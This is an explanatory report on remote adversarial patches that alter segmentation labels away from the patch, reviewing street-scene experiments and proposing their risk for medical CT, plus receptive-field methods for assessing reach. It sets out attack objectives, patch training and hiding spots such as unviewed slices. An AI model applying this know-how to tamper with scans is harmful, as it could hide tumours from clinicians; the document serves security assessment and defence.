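# Adversarial patches that change distant labels in medical scan segmentation: the attack, the clinical harm and the assurance methods

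## How software segments a scan, and what a remote patch is

Medical image segmentation gives every point of a scan a label, such as liver, tumour or background. Hospitals use segmentation software to outline organs before radiotherapy, measure tumours and prepare for surgery. This software is part of a large market for medical AI. *nnFoundation* (Harsy, Wald and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 1,400 medical AI algorithms have regulatory approval, and that more than three-quarters of them deal with radiology.

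Like other neural networks, segmentation software can make mistakes when someone deliberately alters its input. A remote patch is a small altered region of an image that makes the software mislabel a part the patch does not cover. Researchers have measured this effect on street photographs, and one of them has proposed the attack for medical scans, but nobody appears to have published a direct test on medical segmentation software. Whether the attack would work there depends a good deal on how the software assigns labels.

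### One abdominal CT, from scanner to clinician

A CT scan of a patient with a suspected liver tumour is a stack of cross-sectional images, or slices. Each point in the stack is a voxel, the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel, and holds one number that measures how strongly the tissue there absorbs X-rays. *A Comprehensive Survey of Medical Image Segmentation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common research collection of abdominal CTs with 85 to 198 slices per scan, each 512 by 512 pixels. A scan with 150 of these slices has about 39 million voxels, and segmentation software labels every one. The set of voxels that share a label is a mask.

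The scanner saves the scan in DICOM, the standard format for medical images, and sends it to the PACS, the hospital system that stores and distributes images. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* describes a hospital network in which the PACS then forwards the finished study to a cloud server, which selects and runs suitable algorithms for each series of images. The masks return to the PACS as overlays for a radiologist to check, and summary results reach the radiology report by a separate route. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reports that organ segmentation often works this way, with a server receiving the scan and returning the result for review beside the original.

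The next step depends on what the mask is for. In radiotherapy planning, staff need outlines of the healthy organs that the beam should spare. According to its March 2025 FDA clearance, Siemens's AI-Rad Companion Organs RT turns a CT series into contours, which a clinician confirms or rejects in a preview window before they go to the treatment planning system. A hospital can switch off the preview, but staff must still review the contours in the planning system, and edit them where necessary, before planning begins. Seg Pro V3, from the Taiwanese company Ever Fortune.AI, has no user interface. It covers 44 organs in the abdomen and pelvis on CT, and under its January 2026 FDA clearance, clinicians must review its output before using it. Neither product is meant to find tumours.

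Tumour measurement therefore needs other software. Once a tumour has a mask, its volume is the number of voxels in the mask times the volume of one voxel, and a doctor can compare that figure from one scan to the next. *A vendor-agnostic, PACS integrated, and DICOM-compatible software-server pipeline for testing segmentation algorithms* (Zhang, LaBelle and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that displays masks and volumes at the radiologist's workstation, so that a hospital can test an algorithm on new scans as they arrive. *Clinical implementation of artificial intelligence in neuroradiology* describes a tool for brain tumours on MRI that runs inside the PACS and takes under five seconds. The clinician approves or corrects the mask, and the PACS stores it.

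The third use is surgical planning. In liver surgery, for example, masks of the liver, vessels and tumour show the surgeon how close the tumour lies to the large vessels and how much healthy liver would remain after an operation. In all three uses, a person sees the mask before it affects the patient's care. The later section on clinical harm covers how many errors that person would catch.

### How the network labels a voxel

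Many medical segmentation networks are based on U-Net, which Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015) designed for microscope images. U-Net has an encoder, which condenses the image, and a decoder, which expands the result back towards full size.

The encoder begins with small filters, each of which multiplies a 3-by-3 block of pixels by learned weights and writes the sum of the products into a new grid. One filter might respond to edges and another to a speckled texture. After two rounds of filtering, the network keeps only the largest value in each 2-by-2 block, which halves the grid's width and height, and then applies twice as many filters. Four halvings shrink a slice 512 pixels wide to a grid 32 wide, where a single 3-by-3 filter spans at least 48 pixels of the original slice. Each position in that small grid summarises a wide area but loses the exact location of edges within it.

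The decoder reverses the halvings. At each step it doubles the grid's resolution and joins on a copy of the encoder's finer grid at the same scale, through a link called a skip connection. The coarse grid supplies information about the neighbourhood, the copied grid supplies the exact position of edges, and further filters combine them. A last layer computes a score for each class at every pixel. These scores are converted into probabilities that add up to 1, and the pixel takes the class with the highest probability. Versions for CT and MRI do the same with cubes of voxels instead of squares of pixels, usually processing the scan in blocks.

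The network is built this way because local texture is not enough to label a pixel. An earlier method labelled each pixel from a square around it, but Ronneberger and colleagues pointed out that a small square gives little context, while a large one reduces positional accuracy. The problem is acute in the abdomen. Liver, spleen and bowel wall can have similar densities on CT, and a few voxels of one look much like a few voxels of another. Their positions and neighbouring structures distinguish them. Training adjusts the weights to use whatever evidence lowers the error, including evidence some distance from the voxel being labelled.

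*Context Label Learning* (2022) trained tumour-segmentation networks with and without extra labels for the surrounding anatomy, and its results hint at how much the surroundings matter. Networks trained with the extra labels marked a smaller amount of healthy tissue as liver or kidney tumour and still found about as much of the real tumour. The experiment tested what networks learn from their training labels, so it did not measure how far away a voxel can be and still influence a label.

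Newer designs have not replaced the U-Net family. When Harsy and colleagues compared pretrained models on 34 segmentation datasets, only their own convolutional model beat nnU-Net, a version of U-Net that configures itself for each dataset. Convolutional networks are built from small sliding filters, whereas transformers can relate distant parts of their input directly. In *Benchmarking CNN-based Models against Transformer-based Models for Abdominal Multi-Organ Segmentation* (2026), a convolutional network still outperformed three transformer-based ones on abdominal CT.

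Segmentation models are nevertheless starting to use wider context. HoloCT, described in *A 3D foundation model unifying CT interpretation and segmentation* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026), has one encoder for the whole scan and another for fine detail, and uses information from both to produce the masks. In such a design, any part of the scan can in principle affect any label.

### Scoring a mask

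Developers judge a mask by its overlap with a reference mask, usually one that an expert drew. The Dice score is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two masks' sizes. Intersection over union, or IoU, is the overlap divided by the size of the region that the two masks cover together. If the expert marked 100 voxels as tumour, the software marked 80, and 60 voxels appear in both masks, the Dice score is 120/180, or about 0.67, and the IoU is 60/120, or 0.5.

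- Dice = 2 × 60 / (100 + 80) = 0.67
- IoU = 60 / (100 + 80 − 60) = 0.50

Both scores run from 0 for no overlap to 1 for perfect agreement, and IoU is the lower of the two whenever the overlap is partial. Across 272 kinds of organ and lesion, HoloCT reached a mean Dice of 0.816, compared with 0.799 for a set of 82 nnU-Net models that Xie and colleagues trained on individual datasets. The brain-tumour tool inside the PACS had a median of 0.86.

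A segmentation can have a high Dice score and still contain a serious local error. If the mask of a 1,500-millilitre liver is perfect except for a 15-millilitre hole, roughly a ball three centimetres across, the score is still 0.995. An attacker would need a hole no larger than that to hide a lesion, so a high average score is little evidence that a model resists attack.

### Adversarial examples

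An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual definition, which is a clean image plus a change δ whose size stays below a limit ε, so that the change is hard to see. Random noise of the same strength typically does far less damage. The attacker calculates whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would increase the model's error, shifts all the pixels in the direction that increases it, and repeats.

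That calculation needs the model's internal parameters, and an attack that uses them is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the parameters. The attacker may instead send the model many trial images and learn from its outputs, or may build the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the real one. Dong and colleagues consider black-box conditions closer to clinical practice. A vendor can keep its parameters secret, but substitutes are easy to obtain because the code of nnU-Net is public, and Harsy and colleagues have released their pretrained models for use with it.

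### Where the alteration sits

Segmentation labels each pixel, so an attacker can choose where in the output to change labels, which isn't possible with a single-label classifier. *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2019) defines the altered image as X + M ⊙ δ, where X is the clean image, δ is the change, and M is 1 at pixels the attacker may alter and 0 everywhere else. A second map, F, marks the pixels whose labels the attacker wants to change. The attacker looks for a δ that changes the labels in F and leaves all other labels as they were. There are three cases, depending on how M and F overlap.

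When the noise covers the whole image, M is 1 everywhere. This is the most studied attack on medical images. Dong and colleagues list fourteen attack studies that include medical segmentation, and most spread faint changes across the scan. In a hospital the scan is a file, so this attack is less open to the objection that critics raise in robotics and driving, which is that nobody can repaint an entire street.

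A patch on the object itself lies inside the target region. The idea began with classifiers. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown and colleagues (2017) printed a conspicuous patch that made a classifier output a class of their choosing wherever the patch appeared in view. But a classifier gives one label to the whole picture, so there is no separate region whose label a patch could change. In segmentation, *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports a printed patch on a cylinder that made the network label the cylinder's pixels as a cube. The medical equivalent would be to alter the tumour, the one place a radiologist is sure to inspect.

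A remote patch shares no pixels with the target region. Nakka and Salzmann called this an indirect local attack and gave the example of a sticker on a building that removes nearby cars and pedestrians from the label map. Mirsky (2023), in *IPatch*, named it the remote adversarial patch and explained that it works through context. Water in a picture raises the model's confidence that there is a boat beside it, so a patch that imitates the right surroundings can change labels at a distance. A remote patch can be faint or obvious, since it is defined only by its location.

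Mirsky suggested that, in a medical scan, an attacker could put the patch in the dark part of the image, where noise is common, or in slices that nobody is investigating, such as the first few. A CT viewer displays a chosen range of densities and shows everything below it as black, whereas the software starts from the stored numbers. An alteration to the file might therefore not appear on screen. However, many products rescale or cut off extreme values before passing them to the model, which might remove the alteration.

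### The question to be judged

Could altering a region of a scan that nobody is examining change the mask of an organ or tumour elsewhere, and how would one know?

Experiments have shown that changes to a whole image can corrupt the masks of medical scans. They have also shown that remote patches can change distant labels in street photographs, far more in networks that use wide context than in an older one that does not, though Mirsky let the patch take pixel values outside the range of a real photograph. The closest medical measurement is *When Background Matters* (2026), which left the diagnostically important part of each image unchanged and altered only squares of the background. This misled vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, but the paper did not attack a model that draws masks.

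It is reasonable to infer from the street-scene experiments that a remote patch could also produce a wrong liver mask, since medical networks use context for the same reason street-scene networks do. But a CT model often processes the scan in blocks, and a patch outside a block cannot affect the labels inside it unless another part of the system connects them. The street-scene experiments also do not show that a patch could keep to believable CT values and still work, or that a clinician would accept the resulting mask.

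A tester can detect the patch's effect by segmenting the same scan with and without the patch and comparing the two masks voxel by voxel. This comparison isn't available to a clinician, who has only the scan as received and its mask.

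## How a patch changes labels far away: the street-scene experiments

Most measurements of patches that change distant labels come from street photographs taken from a car, because driving researchers already had large labelled image collections, trained networks and an obvious attacker to study, someone who puts a sticker on a wall. The experiments are relevant to medical scans because they show how far from a patch a segmentation network's labels can change, and in which network designs the effect reaches furthest.

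### The attack as an optimisation

Nakka and Salzmann set up the attack as a search for pixel changes that do two jobs at once. As before, M marks the pixels the attacker may alter and F the pixels to be relabelled. In an indirect attack they do not overlap, so M ⊙ F = 0. The attacker looks for the change δ that makes this total as small as possible:

- Σ (over F = 1) J(wanted label, output) + Σ (over F = 0) J(original label, output)
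- subject to ‖M ⊙ δ‖ < ε

The output is the network's prediction for the altered image, X + M ⊙ δ. J is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the stated label. J is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

The sum over F = 1 is small only when the target region takes the label the attacker wants. To hide a car, Nakka and Salzmann used the label of the nearest background, such as road. In a liver scan, F would mark the tumour and the attacker's chosen label would be healthy liver. The sum over F = 0 is small only when every other pixel keeps its label, so the rest of the map looks normal. The limit ε caps the size of the change. An attacker who will accept any wrong label can instead use a sum over F = 1 that falls as the original label becomes less probable.

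The original labels in this total are the network's own predictions on the clean image, so the attacker needs no expert annotation. In a hospital, the attacker would not need a radiologist's outlines.

A change found this way is fitted to one image. To make a patch that works on many, the attacker trains it by a method called expectation over transformation. Each step draws some images, pastes the patch into them at random positions and sizes, measures how far the resulting labels are from the wanted ones, and adjusts the patch to reduce the average error. In *IPatch*, Mirsky minimizes the average, over images x, positions l and scales s, of the difference between S(A(x, P, l, s)) ⊙ m and t. Here A pastes the patch P into the image, S is the segmentation network, m blanks out everything except the target region, and t is the pattern the attacker wants there. Unlike Nakka and Salzmann's objective,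 Mirsky's has no term for the rest of the image, so nothing discourages the patch from changing other labels.

The way a patch is trained greatly affects how well it works. Mirsky trained a patch on 70,000 street images, starting with a single position and widening the range one pixel at a time. This outperformed training on all positions from the start by 35%. A tester's patches may therefore fail because the model is robust or just because they were poorly trained.

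### Why context carries the effect

The attacker calculates backwards through the network, from the score of a target pixel to the pixels under the patch. The patch influences that score only if a chain of filters connects the two. Even then, its influence has to outweigh the evidence in the target region to change the label.

Designers have added such chains on purpose, to bring in context. The networks that Nakka and Salzmann attacked differ mainly in how they do it:

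- FCN, an early fully convolutional network, draws on a fairly limited neighbourhood around each pixel.
- DRN spaces out the points its filters read, so that each filter spans a wider area.
- PSPNet averages its features over large regions of the image and attaches those averages to every position.
- PSANet learns connections between each position and all the others.
- DANet uses attention, in which each position takes a weighted sum of the features everywhere else.

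In PSPNet, for example, a patch that shifts a regional average changes the information available at every pixel that uses that average. FCN, PSPNet and PSANet share the ResNet-50 encoder, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of the context module.

### How success falls with distance

For the targeted attacks, Nakka and Salzmann used 150 images from Cityscapes, a standard collection of street photographs, in which vehicles cover at least 8% of the picture. They shrank the images to 1024 by 512 pixels. They tried to relabel all the moving objects, such as cars and pedestrians, as background by altering only the parts of the image showing fixed things, such as road, buildings and sky. They measured success as the share of targeted pixels that took the wanted label, and stopped each attack once that share reached 90%.

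When the attacker could alter all of the background, the attack relabelled 85% of the targeted pixels in PSPNet and PSANet, and 29% in FCN, even though it changed no pixel by more than 1% of the brightness range.

They then barred the attacker from altering anything within a set distance of a moving object, but allowed much stronger changes elsewhere. The table gives targeted success under the l-infinity test, which limits the largest change at any one pixel. The U-Net row comes from the paper's supplement.

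| Network | 0 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 150 pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FCN | 64% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN | 86% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet | 90% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet | 90% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet | 90% | 71% | 65% | 47% |
| U-Net | 89% | 70% | 60% | 47% |

At 100 pixels, about a tenth of the image's width, the attack had no effect on FCN but still relabelled most of the targeted pixels in PSPNet and PSANet. Even in the worst case, at least 95% of the pixels outside the target kept their labels. So a remote attack can leave the rest of the map looking right, at least when the attacker tailors it to one image.

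These figures do not show how far the effect of a small patch can reach. The attacker could alter every background pixel beyond the set distance, which is usually a large part of the picture. The changes were also large, with the largest averaging between 25% and 49% of the full brightness range at distances of 50 pixels or more.

Nakka and Salzmann repeated the test with a limit on the total size of the change (the l2 test). PSANet again did badly, with an attack success rate of 66% at 100 pixels. For PSPNet, the main paper gives 23% at that distance and the supplement gives 56%. The 23% may be a copying error, because it matches PSPNet's l-infinity result at 150 pixels.

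### Smaller areas and a universal patch

Two further experiments by Nakka and Salzmann come closer to a real patch. In one, they divided the background into blocks of 60 by 120 pixels, searched for the blocks with the most influence on the moving objects, and altered only those. With 95% of the background left alone, the attack relabelled 44% of the targeted pixels in PSANet, 21% in PSPNet and DANet, and 1% in FCN. The blocks could lie right beside the objects, so this is a test of area and not of distance. On Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, the supplement gives 68% for PSANet and 13% for FCN. (The table for this experiment in the main paper repeats the Cityscapes numbers.)

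The other experiment used a universal patch, which is one fixed pattern for every image. The patch was trained on 100 Cityscapes images, placed at the centre of each image, and tested on 400 others. It was meant to make as many labels as possible wrong, anywhere in the image. The table shows the share of all pixels whose label changed.

| Network | Patch covers 1% | 2.3% | 4% | 9% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
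| FCN | 2% | 4% | 9% | 18% |
| DRN | 3% | 8% | 14% | 28% |
| DANet | 4% | 10% | 15% | 42% |
| PSPNet | 3% | 11% | 27% | 83% |
| PSANet | 37% | 60% | 70% | 90% |
| U-Net | 26% | 58% | 76% | 90% |

These totals include the pixels under the patch, so the relevant figure is the excess over the patch's own area. In FCN the damage stayed in and around the patch, but in PSANet a patch covering 1% of the image changed more than a third of the labels. Causing any wrong label is much easier than causing a chosen label in a chosen place, however, and this experiment provides little evidence about whether one universal patch could reliably erase a particular object.

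Nakka and Salzmann concluded that more accurate networks are more sensitive to indirect attacks, because the context that makes them accurate also carries the attack. Their evidence for the role of context is better than their evidence for the role of accuracy. DRN was easier to fool than FCN, although it was slightly less accurate on clean images, with a mean IoU of 0.64 against 0.66. U-Net, which they had to train themselves, reached a mean IoU of only 0.34 but was about as vulnerable as PSANet. The U-Net result is relevant to medical products because many medical networks descend from U-Net, but it is weak evidence, since a badly trained network may be fragile for reasons unrelated to its design.

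### IPatch: a chosen label in a chosen place

Mirsky published *IPatch* as a preprint in 2021 and in a journal in 2023. The patch had to do more than in the universal test, since a small square had to give a specific region a specific label. Mirsky trained 37 models on CamVid, a collection of 480 by 360 pixel street images, by pairing eight encoders with five segmentation designs and excluding three incompatible pairings. An attack counted as successful if at least 80% of the target region took the chosen class. Mirsky left out images in which the region already had that class.

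The most detailed tests used the model that was most accurate on CamVid and a separate patch for each image. The standard patch was 80 pixels wide and the target was 20 pixels wide, and their listed coordinates were about 120 pixels apart. After three minutes of training per patch, attacks meant to change the target's label to "building" succeeded in about 65% of images, and those meant to change it to "tree" succeeded in about 50%. On clean images, the model labelled the target "building" 0.3% of the time and never labelled it "tree". Many of the patches were still improving when training stopped.

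Mirsky then varied one factor at a time on 20 images, recording the model's confidence in the chosen class.

Confidence rose roughly in line with the patch's width. A patch needed to be about 60 to 75 pixels wide, covering 2% to 3% of the image, to fool the model. Nearly all attacks worked with patches 100 pixels wide, which covered 5% to 6% of the image.

The attack stayed strong for every class until the patch was about 62% of the way from the centre of the image to the bottom right corner. Beyond that, it weakened sharply for "tree" and "sky". Mirsky's explanation is that the bottom corner of a street scene has little to do with trees or sky, so the attack has less context to exploit there.

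**Target size.** Targeting an area three times as wide as the region that mattered improved the result in that region. Targeting much larger areas produced blotches instead. The patch tended to extend existing nearby regions, and enlarging a car is easier than putting a tree in the middle of a road. If medical networks behave the same way, pushing an organ's boundary over a neighbouring lesion would be easier than adding a false, isolated lesion, though nobody has tested this on scans.

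The result also depended on how plausible the new label was at the target location. Mirsky could change the label of almost anything below the horizon to road, but had trouble creating a building label at the top centre of the picture, where buildings rarely appear.

### New images and other models

*IPatch* reports one patch per class for an attacker who cannot prepare a patch for each image. Each patch was trained to work anywhere in the bottom right quarter of the picture, at widths from 50 to 80 pixels. On images not used in training, the success rate of the "building" patch fell to 25%, and the "car" patch hardly worked.

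The text gives a success rate of "0.98%" for "tree", compared with 50% for patches made for single images. This must mean 98%. The plot in the preprint of *IPatch* has an axis from 0 to 1 and lists the classes from most to least successful. "Tree" is second and "building" is fifth, so the rate for "tree" cannot be below 1%. Mirsky also treats the tree result as an improvement. Training on many images therefore made the patches much more successful for one class and much less successful for another, so a tester can't assume that the single-image patch is always the worst case.

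The abstract's figure of "up to 93%" is an average over four classes for the most vulnerable model. To compare models, Mirsky attacked each with four classes, ten images and three minutes of training per image. The paper gives the number of models as both 32 and 36, but the plot shows 32 (eight encoders with four designs each). Every model was vulnerable to at least one class. The FPN and Unet++ designs were the easiest to fool, and the DPN-68 encoder was consistently hard to fool.

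PSPNet was the least vulnerable design in this comparison, although it had been among the more vulnerable in Nakka and Salzmann's. The two experiments used different encoders, images, goals and limits on the patch, and any of these could explain the reversal. Mirsky suspects that skip connections, which U-Net also has, make a network more vulnerable because they give the patch a more direct route to the output. Wide context seems to determine whether a patch can affect a distant target, but the strength of the effect depends on design details, and nobody can yet predict it from a diagram of the network. Developers therefore can't apply a vulnerability ranking from street scenes to medical products.

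Transfer matters most to an attacker without access to the product's parameters. Mirsky took the patches trained on one model and tested them on the other 36. The introduction gives a success rate of "up to 25.3%", but the results section gives 11% to 37%, and Mirsky does not explain the difference. The plotted measure is also unclear, because the axis is labelled "average attack success rate" while the text describes the values as relative increases in confidence. On either figure, most attempts failed. The models also had more in common than competing products would, since Mirsky trained them all on the same images and started every encoder from weights pretrained on ImageNet.

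### Limits of the IPatch result

The most serious limit is that the patch's pixel values were not restricted to a realistic range. An ordinary photograph stores brightness from 0 to 255, and a printed patch cannot go outside that range. The journal version of *IPatch* says that Mirsky did not clip the patch to realistic values, to study how far its influence could extend. The preprint explains that larger inputs push the network's internal signals to extremes and so exploit weak connections between distant regions. The reported success rates are therefore an upper estimate for any system that enforces the normal range, and the paper does not show how much of the effect would remain. The same question arises for medical products that cut off extreme CT values.

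The patch was also clearly visible in the label map, where its own area and nearby regions took on wrong labels. When Mirsky required the rest of the map to stay unchanged, the patch had less effect on distant regions. Nakka and Salzmann kept other labels intact, but with changes spread over a much larger area. It is difficult to combine a small patch and a distant effect with unchanged labels elsewhere. This is somewhat reassuring for a hospital where staff look at the complete set of masks, but less so where the software outputs a mask for only one organ.

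*IPatch* also failed against segmentation models on blank images, which fits the idea that the patch needs existing content to exploit. Mirsky made YOLOv3, a model that draws boxes around objects, detect a non-existent person in the road with 85% success. Remote attacks on YOLOv3 also worked on a blank image. Mirsky could not explain this difference between the models, but it suggests that "exploiting context" only partly explains how these patches work.

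The medical attack is a proposal. An illustration in the preprint of *IPatch* shows a patch adding or hiding lesions in scans, but none of the preprint's experiments used a medical image.

Nakka and Salzmann's 2019 paper demonstrated adversarial patches on segmentation models before IPatch did, and it includes both the indirect attack and the universal patch. *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (2024) also lists that paper before IPatch in its history of the field. Mirsky describes IPatch as the first such demonstration, as far as Mirsky knew. IPatch added a movable patch that gives a distant region a chosen label across many images.

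### Patches with realistic pixel values

Other researchers have kept their patches within the normal range, with more modest results. In *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022) attacked three fast networks meant for cars: ICNet, BiSeNet and DDRNet. They trained each patch on 250 Cityscapes images, tested it on 500 others, and scored only the pixels outside it. They also repeated every test with a random pattern of the same size, to separate the effect of the attack from that of covering part of the picture.

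A trained patch on about 2% of the image lowered the mean IoU from 0.76 to 0.62 in ICNet, from 0.67 to 0.48 in BiSeNet and from 0.77 to 0.70 in DDRNet. A patch on about 9% of the image lowered the scores to 0.43, 0.22 and 0.53. Splitting the same area between two patches usually did more damage. In ICNet, two patches with a combined area of 9% lowered the score to 0.21, compared with 0.43 for one patch. Testing only one patch at a time could therefore miss a weakness.

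Choosing the new label was much harder. Rossolini and colleagues found it very difficult with one patch, so they used two, tailored to a single image. The attack removed the road almost completely from DDRNet's and BiSeNet's maps by relabelling it as pavement, but ICNet's IoU for road fell only from 0.96 to 0.81. The attack also caused large errors for pedestrians but was far from removing them completely, with IoU falling from 0.48–0.65 to 0.19–0.30, depending on the network.

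The team also attached patches to billboards in CARLA, a driving simulator, and printed one for use in a real street. The effect was visible in all three settings, but it was often confined to the area around the patch. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022), a survey, similarly reports that simulated and printed patches in earlier work by Nesti and colleagues lowered accuracy but did not easily corrupt the segmentation. *Adversarial Manhole* (2024) describes patches disguised as manhole covers, which misled segmentation and depth-estimation models in a driving simulation.

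A printed patch has to work on a car's camera from changing angles, in changing light and through a lens, whereas someone who edits a scan file can set the stored values exactly. The street results may therefore understate what an attacker could do to a scan, although the edited values must still be plausible.

The most useful recent comparison is by Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*. They trained one patch for each of seven models, six convolutional networks and one transformer (SegFormer). They clipped each patch to the normal range and placed it at the centre of Cityscapes images, covering about 2% of each image.

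| Model | Mean IoU with a random patch | Mean IoU with its own trained patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PIDNet-L | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| PIDNet-M | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| PIDNet-S | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| ICNet | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| BiSeNetV1 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| BiSeNetV2 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| SegFormer | 0.81 | 0.45 |

Shekhar and colleagues concluded that the damage stays local in convolutional networks and spreads in the transformer. SegFormer's result fits that conclusion and shows that a small patch with realistic values can still do wide damage. BiSeNetV2's result fits less well. The network is convolutional, yet its score fell even further than SegFormer's, which would be surprising if only the pixels near a 2% patch had changed. The type of network is therefore at best a rough guide to how far the damage spreads.

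Patches barely transferred between models in this experiment. A patch trained on one model never lowered another model's score by more than 0.003 compared with the random pattern, even between the three sizes of PIDNet. Mirsky's transfer rates were much higher, but those patches had no limit on their values and the models shared their training. Shekhar and colleagues' result is encouraging for a vendor that keeps its model's parameters secret. But it doesn't show that a determined attacker would fail, because they did not try to make their patches transfer, for instance by training one patch against several models at once.

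### How much control a small patch can have

Kontár and Horváth (2022), in *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, placed a patch of 2 by 2 pixels on the lamp of a parked car and changed the labels of 7,461 pixels. This was a direct attack, because the patch sat on the object it was meant to alter, but it shows that a tiny patch can change labels across a much larger area.

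Kontár and Horváth also argued that such a patch cannot produce every possible label map. A region of W by H pixels with D classes has D^(WH) possible maps. A network built from simple filters divides its inputs into a finite number of zones and behaves as a linear function within each one. They used the number of zones as an upper limit on the number of maps a patch can produce. For the 19 Cityscapes classes, they calculated that a 2-by-2 patch could completely control the labels in a region of at most 13 by 13 pixels in U-Net, and a 20-by-20 patch could control at most 114 by 114.

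A simpler count gives a tighter limit for the smallest patch. Its four colour pixels, with 8 bits per channel, have 2^96 possible settings, or about 8 × 10^28. On a fixed image, the patch can therefore produce at most that many label maps, which is enough for complete control of at most 22 pixels.

This reasoning rules out an attacker who can draw anything anywhere, but it offers little protection to a patient, because an attacker can hide a tumour by producing any one of the many maps in which it is missing. Kontár and Horváth acknowledge that their limit does not prevent a patch from removing a person from a scene.

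### General-purpose models

The networks above learn a fixed list of classes. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) instead outlines whatever the user indicates, for example by clicking on it. SAM3, released in 2025, also accepts a short phrase and outlines every matching object in the image.

Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, trained one faint pattern on 100 images and added it to every test image. No pixel changed by more than 8 steps out of 255. SAM3's average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding the right objects with accurate masks, fell from 59.4 to 18.7 across five collections. The same pattern, without retraining, lowered the score of SAM3.1, a later version, from 45.8 to 13.7. When the limit was halved to 4 steps, SAM3's score fell only to 56.7. Other teams had already attacked the original SAM and SAM2.

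The pattern covers the whole image, so the experiment does not measure how far a patch's effect reaches, but it is relevant to whether an attack transfers between models. Closely related versions of a general-purpose model may share weaknesses that the separately designed driving networks did not share. If a vendor builds on a public model, attackers can use that model as a good substitute to practise on.

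SAM3 also multiplies the score of every candidate mask by a single probability that the requested object is present anywhere in the image. In principle, a change in one corner that lowered this probability could delete correct masks everywhere. When Wang and colleagues aimed their pattern's score-lowering term at this probability alone, average precision fell only to 57.3. It fell to 37.5 when they targeted the individual candidates' scores instead, and to 18.7 when they targeted both.

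Their video test comes closer to showing a remote effect. SAM3 can follow an object through a video by carrying information from earlier frames into later ones. Wang and colleagues altered only the opening frames of 15-frame clips and scored only the unaltered frames that followed. Average precision fell by 4 points on the remaining 14 frames when they altered the first frame, and by about 10 points on the last frame when they altered the first 14. If a medical product processed scan slices as video frames with such a model, changes to the first few slices could affect the masks on later ones, which is close to what Mirsky proposed.

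## Calculating how far a patch can reach in a medical model

The street-scene experiments measured reach by attacking trained networks. For a medical product, an assessor can begin by calculating the maximum reach, because the software's design sets a distance beyond which a patch cannot affect a label, however well the attacker trained it. The assessor needs to know the network's layers, the size of the blocks in which it processes a scan, and every step before and after the network. The calculation does not show that an attack within that distance would succeed.

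### The receptive field

The receptive field of a label is the part of the input that can influence it. A filter 3 pixels wide gives its output a field 3 pixels wide. A second filter of the same width combines three neighbouring outputs whose fields overlap, which widens the field to 5 pixels, and a third widens it to 7. Fields grow much faster once the network halves the resolution of its grid, because neighbouring grid points are then twice as far apart in the original image.

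*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025), a paper on medical image reconstruction, gives the general rule, which works backwards from the output:

- r(l−1) = s(l) × r(l) + k(l) − s(l)

Here r(l) is the width of the field measured on the grid that layer l produces, k(l) is the width of the layer's filter, and s(l) is its stride, the step between one filter position and the next. The stride is 1 for an ordinary filter and 2 for a layer that halves the grid. Take a network with two 3-wide filters, a 2-wide pooling layer that halves the grid, and two more 3-wide filters. Starting from one output pixel:

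- last two filters: 1 → 3 → 5
- pooling: 2 × 5 + 2 − 2 = 10
- first two filters: 10 → 12 → 14

The receptive field is 14 pixels wide, compared with 9 for the same four filters without pooling. In the reconstruction paper, the receptive field grew from 49 pixels at a depth of one level to 143 at two, 331 at three and more than 640 at four.

The same rule applies to nnU-Net, the self-configuring U-Net. *Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (Isensee, Jaeger and colleagues, 2019) describes the version it builds for liver CT. This network takes blocks of 128 by 128 by 128 voxels and halves their resolution five times, with two 3-wide filters at each level. The rule gives each position in the coarsest grid a field 191 voxels wide, which is already wider than the block, and the decoder widens it further. Isensee and colleagues add halvings so that the field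 covers the entire input. An assessor should therefore assume that any voxel in a block can influence any label in that block.

nnU-Net also contains a layer that the rule leaves out. After each filter it applies instance normalisation, which rescales a whole feature grid by that grid's own mean and standard deviation. A patch that shifts either number changes the values at every position in the block at once. Loos, Pardasani and Awasthi (2024), in *Demystifying the Effect of Receptive Field Size in U-Net Models*, published a free calculator for U-Nets, with rules for filters, pooling, upsampling, skip connections and activation functions. A calculation based only on those layers can give too small a figure for a network that uses instance normalisation.

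### The part with strong influence

The formula gives the theoretical receptive field, which is the whole area that could have an influence. Most of that area usually has very little influence. The part that matters in practice is the effective receptive field. Loos and colleagues measured it by calculating how much the central output pixel changes when each input pixel changes slightly. They trained ten U-Nets of about 31 million parameters each, with theoretical fields 54 to 570 pixels wide, on six collections of medical images.

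In the network with the 570-pixel field, the pixels with significant influence made up roughly 23% of the field for one collection of fetal-head ultrasound images, but only 0.4% for kidney MRI, about the area of a 35-pixel square. These shares are not exact because the measure gives slightly more weight to the most influential pixels. Before training, the fetal-head figure was 0.1%. The effective field therefore depends on the task and the training as well as the network's design, so a vendor has to measure it on the finished model.

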